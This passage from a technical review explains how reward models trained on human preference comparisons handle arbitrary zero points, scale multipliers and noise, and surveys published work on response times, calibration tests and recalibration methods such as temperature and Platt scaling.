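Anchors clearly improved accuracy on MultiPref but barely improved it on HelpSteer2. On PPE-P, two of the models trained on HelpSteer2 without anchors had a log loss above 0.693, the log loss of a constant 50% prediction. All three anchored models had a log loss below 0.693.

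Fixing the zero and the multiplier can't explain these gains, because neither constant affects the predictions that determine accuracy and log loss. The anchor labels must have helped in another way, most obviously by passing on information from the scoring models. On RewardBench, Skywork gets 93.1%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 86.1% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 81.7%, and none of the unanchored models in the comparison had access to their scores. One of the largest gains also came where the reward model was weakest. With 1 billion parameters and MultiPref data, Skywork's anchors raised the accuracy of the mean-and-spread model from 48.1% to 67.0%.

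The larger model with anchors from DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 83.1%, slightly above that judge's own accuracy, so copying the judge does not fully explain the gain. Giving an ordinary reward model the same extra labels would show how much of the gain depends on learning a spread.

Fang and colleagues also found that the predicted means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors, and that the correlation was weaker when anchors were added. They conclude that anchors separate quality from disagreement. But the two changes in their proposition would not affect this correlation, so the drop must come from new information in the labels or from constants that had differed between prompts.

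### A different zero for every prompt

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) explains how prompt-level constants interfere with combining reward models. Developers combine several models so that an error in one does not skew the policy, often by taking the median or lowest score. These statistics are meaningless if the models have different constants for the same prompt.

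Suppose three models score the responses to some prompt at around 0, 10 and 20. The median is then always the score of the model near 10, and the minimum is always the score of the model near 0. Either way, the developer is using only one of the three models, and which one can change from prompt to prompt. An average is safer because the models' constant offsets add the same amount to every response's score, which doesn't change the ranking.

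Eisenstein and colleagues solve this by adding a small penalty to the training loss, proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. Two responses with a margin of 2 then get scores near +1 and −1. The penalty needn't shrink the margin, because the sum of two scores can change while their difference stays the same. Bai and colleagues subtracted averages from the scores of their two reward models, but this set only one zero for all prompts together, so the two models' zeros could still differ on any particular prompt.

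Even with the penalty, scores on different prompts aren't comparable, because the zero for each prompt is halfway between the responses that people happened to compare. An answer that scores 1 on a prompt where both responses were poor may be worse than one that scores −1 where both were excellent. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that reward models trained on labels for single responses, such as whether a summary is factually consistent with its source, have no free constant. Anchor labels have the same advantage.

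### What the constants do to a trained policy

The formula given earlier for the best policy under a KL penalty follows from a trade-off. If the penalty has strength λ, shifting a little probability towards a response gains its score but costs λ × ln(policy probability / reference probability), apart from a constant. At the optimum, the net gain is the same for every response. Solving for the policy's probability gives

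policy probability ∝ reference probability × exp(score/λ)

Adding a constant C to every score for a prompt multiplies each term by exp(C/λ). This factor is the same for all responses, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1. The best policy therefore doesn't depend on the constant for each prompt. The constants matter if a developer compares scores across prompts. For example, keeping every response with a score above 2 as training data would favour the prompts with the highest constants.

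A multiplier does change the policy. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B equally often, λ is 1 and the margin is 1.39. The best policy then produces A 80% of the time. Doubling the scores squares the odds of A, from 4:1 to 16:1, so the best policy produces A 94% of the time. Halving λ has the same effect, so a multiplier shared by all prompts does no harm if the developer tunes λ separately for each reward model.

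However, it can distort a comparison of reward models at the same λ. Fang and colleagues used their MultiPref reward models to train policies with 1 billion parameters and judged the results with a separate reward model. Policies trained on anchored scores kept improving or held steady, while those trained on majority-vote scores, or on means and spreads without anchors, soon got worse. The researchers list one penalty strength, 0.02, and show that majority votes produce larger margins than vote shares do. Unless they rescaled the scores, the penalty was effectively weaker for the majority-vote policy, which may partly explain why it got worse.

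No single λ can correct for noise that differs between prompts. Suppose A is better than B by the same amount on two prompts, but the second has longer responses and people's choices on it are twice as noisy. If 80% choose A on the first prompt, 67% choose it on the second, and the fitted margins are 1.39 and 0.69. With λ = 1, the policy then produces A 80% of the time on the first prompt and 67% on the second. Both margins are calibrated, but the policy learns less on the prompt that annotators found harder.

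### Comparing groups with different noise

Economists who model choices between products or ways of travelling have the same problem with what they call the scale parameter. Suppose two groups of commuters value time and money identically, but the second group's choices are twice as noisy. A model with the noise fixed at 1 might give the first group coefficients of 0.10 per minute saved and 0.50 per pound saved, and the second group 0.05 and 0.25. Dividing the time coefficient by the money coefficient cancels the noise level, so a minute is worth 20 pence in both groups. Comparing the coefficients directly between groups would wrongly suggest that the second group cares half as much about both time and money.

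A developer can make the same mistake when adding a helpfulness score to a safety score. If the people who judged safety were twice as noisy, the safety score has half the spread it would otherwise have and counts for half as much as intended. Similarly, if a reward model trained on experts' choices gives larger margins, the experts might care more about the differences, or they might only choose more consistently.

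*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a person's choices to estimate how much weight that person gives to each of several reward scores. In its model, the log-odds of a choice are the weighted sum of the score differences, divided by a temperature. Doubling both the weights and the temperature would change nothing, so the paper requires the weights to add up to 1. This convention is enough because only the ratios of the weights matter for the paper's purpose, which is to blend language models that were each trained on one of the rewards. With 100 choices per simulated user, the simulated users preferred their own blend to an equal one in 64% to 92% of decided comparisons, depending on the task.

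The blend depends only on the proportions, so the convention does not affect it, but the convention also does not make one user's strength of preference comparable with another's.

### How noise reveals size

Noise makes each label less reliable, but without it comparisons would contain no direct information about how much better one option is than another. If people always chose the better option, scores of 0, 1 and 2 would produce the same choices as scores of 0, 1 and 10. If choices instead follow the sigmoid of the score difference, people choose the top option over the middle one 73% of the time in the first case and 99.99% in the second.

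*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves this for agents that collect rewards over a sequence of steps, like those that Christiano and colleagues trained. A person compares two pieces of behaviour, and the probability of each choice is the sigmoid of β times the difference in total reward, where β is the inverse of the temperature. If the comparisons cover every possible piece of behaviour, the choice probabilities determine the reward of every possible step exactly.

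The comparisons include an empty piece of behaviour whose total reward is 0, so they also determine the zero point of the rewards. If people compare only complete runs, the data can't determine a constant added to every run's total reward, and the same is true for chatbot responses. Noiseless comparisons can never determine the multiplier on the rewards. In some environments, they are also consistent with any change to the step rewards that preserves their order and keeps zero at zero.

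The result assumes that β is known. The choice probabilities depend only on β times the reward, so if β is unknown, reward differences are again determined only up to a multiplier. Their ratios don't depend on that multiplier, so one could still learn that the gap between the top two options is nine times the gap between the bottom two.

The errors must also become rarer as the difference grows, in exactly the way that the sigmoid describes. If people instead made mistakes 10% of the time on every pair, the better option would always win 90% of the time, and the comparisons would reveal only the order of the options. Skalse and colleagues stress that their result relies heavily on the form of the noise and on unlimited data, with every pair compared many times. They also expect real human choices to depart from such assumptions.

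### Stated strength and response times

Annotators can say how strong their preference is. In the ordinal method of Afsharrad and colleagues, a preference counts as "significantly better" when the margin plus noise passes a threshold. Doubling the noise, the thresholds and the margins together changes neither the probability of any rating nor the ratio of a margin to a threshold. The threshold can then serve as the unit, like the gap between the two anchors. This works across annotators only if they all use "significantly better" for differences of the same size.

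Response times offer a different kind of evidence. Psychologists often describe a choice with the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches a boundary at +b, where the person chooses A, or −b, where the person chooses B. The evidence drifts at a rate v, the difference in utility between the options. The model implies

P(A over B) = sigmoid(2bv)

average response time = b × tanh(bv) / v

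The choice probability depends only on b times v, so a hasty person with a strong preference can choose A as often as a careful person with a weak one. For example, b = 1 with v = 0.69 and b = 2 with v = 0.35 both give 80%. But the response times are 0.87 and 3.46 units on average, so the careful person takes four times as long. Response times therefore make it possible to estimate b and v separately, while choices alone give only their product.

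Response times are also informative when nearly everyone makes the same choice. Moving from 99% to 99.9% agreement adds fewer than one vote in 100, but in this model it cuts the average response time by about a third. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that when rewards are linear in known features, the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that their method, which also uses response times, avoids this. Their main analysis sets the boundary to 1. If the boundary is unknown, their method learns the reward divided by it, so the reward is known only up to a multiplier.

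Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, also estimate the boundary, using the fastest responses, which become rarer as the boundary moves further out. They then weight each choice by its response time and prove that the average of these weighted choices approaches the population's average utility difference as the data grows. The result holds even if every person is anonymous and answers only once. Shirali and colleagues had shown that choices alone cannot determine that average difference.

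The method assumes that everyone has the same boundary and so, in effect, the same temperature. It also fixes the amount of random noise in the evidence per unit of time. If that noise, the boundary and the utility difference all doubled, the choices and response times would not change. Using response times therefore replaces an assumption about noise in people's choices with one about noise in the evidence behind them.

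In simulations with a known scale, the error of Echenique and colleagues' method kept falling with more data, while the error of a Bradley-Terry fit levelled off. They also tested the method on 13,793 real choices by 98 people between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. Its estimate had a cosine similarity of about 0.998 with the average of separate fits to each person, compared with 0.993–0.994 for a pooled Bradley-Terry model. Cosine similarity compares the direction of the estimated preferences and ignores their length, so the results on real data don't show whether the method finds the right scale.

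Response times would be easy to collect. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) points out that researchers can recover them from time stamps even in experiments designed for other purposes. But the times may be of little use if annotators do other tasks besides choosing.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) tested this on MultiPref. The method ranks comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the margins to follow that order. To allow for fast and slow readers, it can rank each annotator's comparisons separately. In simulations with noisy response times, it matched a Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% as much data. On MultiPref's real annotations, response times did not help. The researchers suggest this is because the annotators also rated separate qualities and wrote justifications, which lengthened the recorded times.

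Stated strength raised accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench 2 by 0.6 percentage points, which could be chance. Ranking comparisons by how many of the four annotators agreed raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

None of these gains shows that the multiplier is right. Kaufmann and colleagues note that, under reasonable assumptions, knowing which preferences are stronger determines the utilities only up to a linear transformation, which leaves both the zero and the unit undetermined. Their measure of how well a model learns the sizes of differences is a correlation, so doubling every score would not change it. Agreement between annotators is an estimate of the choice probability, so it can make the fitted margins more accurate in units of the noise, but it cannot be used to determine how large the noise is.

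## The RewardBench 2 calibration test and methods of recalibration

A trained reward model's probabilities can only be checked on data it wasn't trained on. Thies and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry reward models on the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives four responses to each prompt and marks one as correct. They excluded two models trained with quantile regression because that method doesn't produce Bradley-Terry scores.

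With four responses, a reward model's prediction that response 1 is the best is

P(response 1 is best) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄))

This is the Plackett-Luce model, which becomes the Bradley-Terry model when there are only two responses. For example, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give probabilities of 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. The researchers pooled the four probabilities from every prompt, sorted them into ten bins of equal width and computed the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between predicted and observed frequency. They excluded the benchmark's Ties category, where a prompt can have several correct answers and more than four responses.

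Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. Model rankings by ECE correlated most strongly, though not perfectly, with the overall leaderboard score. Among the categories, the correlation was strongest for Focus, which tests whether a model detects off-topic answers, and for Safety. It was weakest for Math and for Precise Instruction Following, which tests whether a response meets constraints that a program can check.

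Thies and colleagues may not have used the formula above. In their appendix, they print it without the exponentials, as one score divided by the sum of all four. For scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, that would give "probabilities" of 100%, 50%, 0% and −50%. Adding an arbitrary constant of 10 to every score would change them to 29%, 26%, 24% and 21%. All four would then fall in one bin with an average of 25%, and since one response in four is correct, the ECE would be close to zero however bad the model was. The researchers probably did exponentiate the scores, since they describe the predictions as Plackett-Luce probabilities and exponentiate the scores in their other experiments, but they don't confirm it in the paper.

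### What the test measures

RewardBench 2 records which answer is correct, and this can differ greatly from how many people prefer it. Its calibration test therefore measures whether a model's confidence matches its chance of picking the correct answer. Suppose that, for each prompt in a set, 70% of people would pick the correct answer as the best of the four and 10% would pick each of the others. A reward model that predicts exactly these shares gives the correct answer 0.70 and each wrong answer 0.10, but the test always counts the correct answer as the best. The model's ECE is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.15, although it makes no error about people's preferences. A model that gave the correct answer 0.99 would have an ECE of only 0.005, while greatly overstating how much people agree.

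Pooling also makes the ECE smaller than it would be in a test on pairs. If a model assigns 0.97 to its top-ranked response and 0.01 to each of the other three, but the top-ranked response is correct only 80% of the time, the model is overconfident by 17 percentage points. Its pooled ECE is only 0.085, half of that, because three-quarters of the predictions are the 0.01s, which have smaller errors.

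The correlation between calibration and accuracy may be partly arithmetic. If two models both assign their top-scoring response an average probability of 85%, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 65%, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 5 and 20 points. The more accurate model is better calibrated even though both are equally confident.

Thies and colleagues suggest that calibration follows accuracy less closely in Math and Precise Instruction Following because one small mistake makes a whole answer wrong in those categories, while relevance and safety are matters of degree. That is plausible, but differences in category size could produce the same pattern, because they computed the ECE from pooled predictions, which gives categories with more prompts more influence. Computing a separate ECE for each category would help decide between the two explanations.

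The researchers prove that calibration on pairs and calibration on top choices don't imply each other, so a good result on four responses wouldn't prove that the sigmoid is right for two. In an example using numbers from one of their tables, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest divide evenly among the other four orders. People then split 50–50 on every pair, so equal scores give the right probability for each pair. But equal scores also predict that 33% of people will pick B as their favourite, and only 17% do.

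A related problem appeared in data about real preferences, which consisted of 170 people's rankings of six German political parties and 602 people's rankings of films. A method that learned a separate probability for each pair of items was the best calibrated on pairs, but converting its probabilities into a single strength per item made its calibration poor.

### Four ways to correct a margin

Recalibration leaves the reward model unchanged and replaces the sigmoid with a curve fitted to new labels. The developer needs two sets of labelled pairs that were not used in training, one to fit the curve and one to test it.

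Temperature scaling divides every margin d by one number, T, chosen to minimize the log loss of sigmoid(d/T). Suppose the model predicts 95% for a set of pairs, but the response it favours wins only 80% of the time. A 95% prediction corresponds to a margin of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, and an 80% prediction to a margin of 1.39, so T = 2.94/1.39, or about 2.1, corrects these pairs. The same T also changes 70% to 60% and 99% to 90%, whether or not those predictions needed correcting. When the fitting data contains many different margins, the best T is the one at which the prediction errors, each multiplied by its margin, add up to zero, so errors at large margins count more and errors at different margins can cancel.

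Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, in sigmoid(a × d + b). The slope a has the same role as 1/T in temperature scaling, and b shifts every prediction in favour of the response listed first. Swapping the two responses reverses the sign of d, so the predictions for the two orders add up to 1 only if b is zero. A nonzero b makes sense if the order carries information, as in chess, where White's advantage of 35 rating points corresponds to a b of 0.2. For two chatbot answers in random order, b should be zero, which makes Platt scaling the same as temperature scaling.

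Histogram binning makes no assumption about the shape of the calibration curve. It sorts the fitting pairs into bins by predicted probability, records how often the first response won in each bin, and uses that share as the corrected probability for every new pair in the bin. Two pairs with predictions of 0.86 and 0.94 may get the same corrected value, which loses some of the ranking by confidence. Each bin also needs many pairs to estimate the share precisely. With 200 pairs and a share of 0.78, the standard error is still about three percentage points.

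Isotonic regression chooses the steps from the data and requires only that the curve never falls. It sorts the pairs by margin and merges neighbouring groups until no group has a lower winning share than the one before it. If four groups of 100 pairs have shares of 0.55, 0.70, 0.64 and 0.82, the middle two are out of order, so both get their average, 0.67. The method can overfit at the ends. If the favourite happened to win all of the few pairs with the largest margins, the curve reaches 100% there, and the log loss is infinite if the favourite later loses a pair with a margin that large.

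The invented test set of 1,000 pairs from the introduction to calibration shows the differences. Here every prediction in a bin equals the bin's average, and the higher-scored response comes first:

| Original prediction | Pairs | Observed share | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling | Histogram binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 500 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
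| 0.90 | 200 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

The best temperature, 1.66, lowers the ECE from 0.061 to 0.012. Platt scaling fits better, with a = 0.52 and b = 0.11, but it gives a probability of 53% at a margin of zero, where both responses have the same reward. Histogram binning has zero error, and so does isotonic regression, because the shares already rise from row to row. This is not evidence of calibration, since both methods take the shares from the same pairs used to test them.

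### Published results

Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, applied temperature scaling to language models acting as judges. Eight judges each scored about 25,000 pairs of chatbot answers on six criteria, and the score difference replaced the reward margin. They fitted the temperature to human votes on the same pairs. For the best-calibrated judge, the plain sigmoid had an ECE of 0.14, and a temperature of 2 reduced it to 0.03. The fitted temperatures ranged from 1.7 to 2.8, so the plain sigmoid was overconfident for all eight judges.

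The correction also improved the chatbots' Elo ratings. When the researchers counted each judge's verdict as a full win, loss or tie, the ratings differed from those based on human votes by 46 points on average. Using the calibrated probabilities instead reduced the error to 18 points and hardly changed the order of the chatbots. The original ratings were too spread out, as FIDE's were.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trains a reward model on 186,000 chatbot responses, using the users' next messages as evidence of satisfaction, and applies Platt scaling to it. The model's score is an expected rating from 1 to 4. The paper fits a and b on half of the Normal pairs in RM-Bench, a benchmark with one designated better response per pair, and reports an ECE of 2.76% on the other half. It reports 8.81% for ArmoRM, an existing reward model.

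The low figure depends on the rescaling. About half the pairs had margins above 0.2, and the model was right on 87% of them. Its overall accuracy was 77% or 78%, depending on its size, so it must have been right on roughly 67–70% of the remaining pairs. The plain sigmoid would give those pairs a probability of no more than 55%, which is too low because the margins are differences in expected ratings rather than log-odds.

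Peng and colleagues describe the margin as the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. Under that definition, every label would be a win for the first response, and the fit would push b towards infinity, so they presumably used the size of the margin and recorded whether the model scored the chosen response higher. A low ECE after Platt scaling doesn't prove that the margin is informative. With a = 0 and b = 1.27, every pair gets a probability of 78%, which is well calibrated for a model with 78% accuracy. Accuracy also rises with the margin, which is better evidence that the margin is informative.

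*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) changes the training instead of correcting the output. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. To test calibration on RewardBench, the researchers grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, and compared the predictions with quality labels that GPT-4o and people had checked. The ECE was 10.62% for the basic version and 5.18% for a version also trained on quality labels.

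The baseline, labelled only "Qwen-2.5-32B" after its underlying language model, had an ECE of 26.72%. The comparison therefore probably doesn't show how an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would have done. The best version was also trained on the same three quality levels that the test used. The calculation doesn't use the margin between two responses, so the result doesn't show whether the sigmoid of that margin is calibrated.

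| Source | What the probability predicts | Correction | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kargi and Salinas | Which answer a person votes for, ties excluded | Temperature scaling | 14% before, 3% after |
| Peng and colleagues | Whether the model picks the benchmark's chosen response | Platt scaling | 2.76% after |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* | Whether one response is bad, normal or good | New training method | 5.18% |

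These figures can't be meaningfully ranked because they concern different events and labels, and two were measured after a correction fitted to the same kind of data as the test. ECE also depends on the number of bins and pairs. A fair comparison would test every model on the same pairs, with the same labels and bins, before and after the same correction.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a careful annotator from one who sometimes clicks at random. The number depends on how divided people are, because careful annotators also disagree with experts on close pairs. For some of their four datasets, they estimated this division by calibrating an existing preference model and treating its output as the true share of people who prefer each response. In three of the datasets, reliable detection took 100 to 500 inspected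 labels per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions.

Overconfident probabilities would have made it look much easier to tell a careful annotator from one who guesses on a fifth of the pairs. If the annotator, when not guessing, and the expert each prefer A with probability 0.95, the careful annotator agrees with the expert on 90.5% of labels and the guessing one on 82.4%. If the true probability is 0.80, the rates are 68.0% and 64.4%, and telling them apart takes roughly ten times as many labels as it does at 0.95.

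The correction has a circular element, though. If the labels used for calibration include random clicks, so do the calibrated probabilities.

### What one curve cannot correct

All four methods assign higher probabilities to larger margins, apart from ties and occasional reversals between histogram bins. If the curve is strictly rising, recalibration changes neither accuracy nor the choice of the best response. Temperature scaling doesn't help much in policy training either, because a developer can get the same effect without calibration data by changing the strength of the KL penalty.

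More flexible curves can't usually be turned back into reward scores. For example, isotonic regression might convert a margin of 1 into log-odds of 0.8 and a margin of 2 into log-odds of 1.2. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, the corrected log-odds are 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 1.2 for A over C. No set of scores can produce all three, because the first two differences add up to 1.6. Of the curves that give even odds at a margin of zero, only a change of temperature keeps the log-odds additive for all margins. This is a reason to use temperature scaling for rewards, but a more flexible curve may be better if the goal is only to predict choices, because the log-odds of real preferences often aren't additive.

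A single curve can also make some predictions worse. Suppose a model predicts a 90% chance that people will prefer the response it favours, on two equally common kinds of prompt. People actually prefer that response 95% of the time on coding questions and 65% of the time on poems. The average is 80%, so a temperature of 1.59, which lowers every prediction to 80%, makes the pooled predictions calibrated. But the error on coding questions grows from 5 to 15 percentage points, while the error on poems falls only from 25 to 15. Separate temperatures of 0.75 for coding and 3.55 for poems would correct both, if the developer thought to separate them and had enough labels for each.

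The mix of responses can also change, most obviously when a policy trains against the reward model. In the earlier example with confident padding, a curve fitted to the old responses would still predict 88% after the true share had fallen to 64.5%.

Kargi and Salinas provide mixed evidence on how often a developer must refit the curve. For five judges, they reused the temperatures fitted to their original data on newer chatbots and on conversations in French. Reusing the temperatures instead of refitting them raised the average error in the Elo ratings only from 23.0 to 23.9 points on the newer chatbots, and from 32.0 to 32.3 on the French data. These figures measure error in the ratings, not in the probabilities for individual pairs, so the temperatures may have transferred less well than the small increases suggest.

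Two judges from the Qwen family did much worse in French. Their best temperatures rose from about 2 to more than 7, because the size of the score difference hardly predicted whether people would agree with the judge. One reversed its verdict on 47% of pairs when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. A high temperature can remove overconfidence but can't add information that the scores lack. Refitting made this judge's probabilities suitably cautious, but the correlation between its ranking of chatbots and the human ranking fell from 0.81 to 0.58.

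### Majority labels and individual votes

The curve also depends on whose choices the fitting labels record. Majority votes overstate individual preferences, as noted earlier, but a temperature can largely undo this. With three annotators per pair, the figures are:

| Share of annotators who prefer A | Share of majority labels for A | Temperature that recovers the first column |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 1.50 |
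| 0.70 | 0.784 | 1.52 |
| 0.80 | 0.896 | 1.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.972 | 1.61 |

The temperatures are so similar that a single value of 1.55 would recover every share in the first column to within one percentage point. With five voters, the temperature for a share of 0.70 would be 1.93. As the number of voters grows, the majority label becomes nearly certain and starts to resemble the single correct answer in RewardBench 2.

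Developers who kept the individual votes for some of the pairs don't need to calculate this correction. They can instead fit the temperature to those votes, even if the reward model was trained on majority labels. The corrected model would look underconfident when tested against majority labels, so the test also needs individual votes.

Fitting to individual votes still corrects only the average probability at each margin. In the ordinary reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested, strongly contested pairs didn't have smaller margins than other pairs, and a new temperature wouldn't change that.

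Votes can also include ties, which a single probability doesn't represent. About 40% of the human votes in Kargi and Salinas's data were ties, which they excluded when fitting the temperature. A calibrated prediction of 80% for A therefore applies only to voters who chose A or B. If 40% of voters call a particular pair a tie, that prediction means 48% choose A and 12% choose B. Ties are probably more common for close pairs than for lopsided ones, so converting the prediction into shares of all votes requires a model of ties, such as the threshold model that Afsharrad and colleagues fitted.
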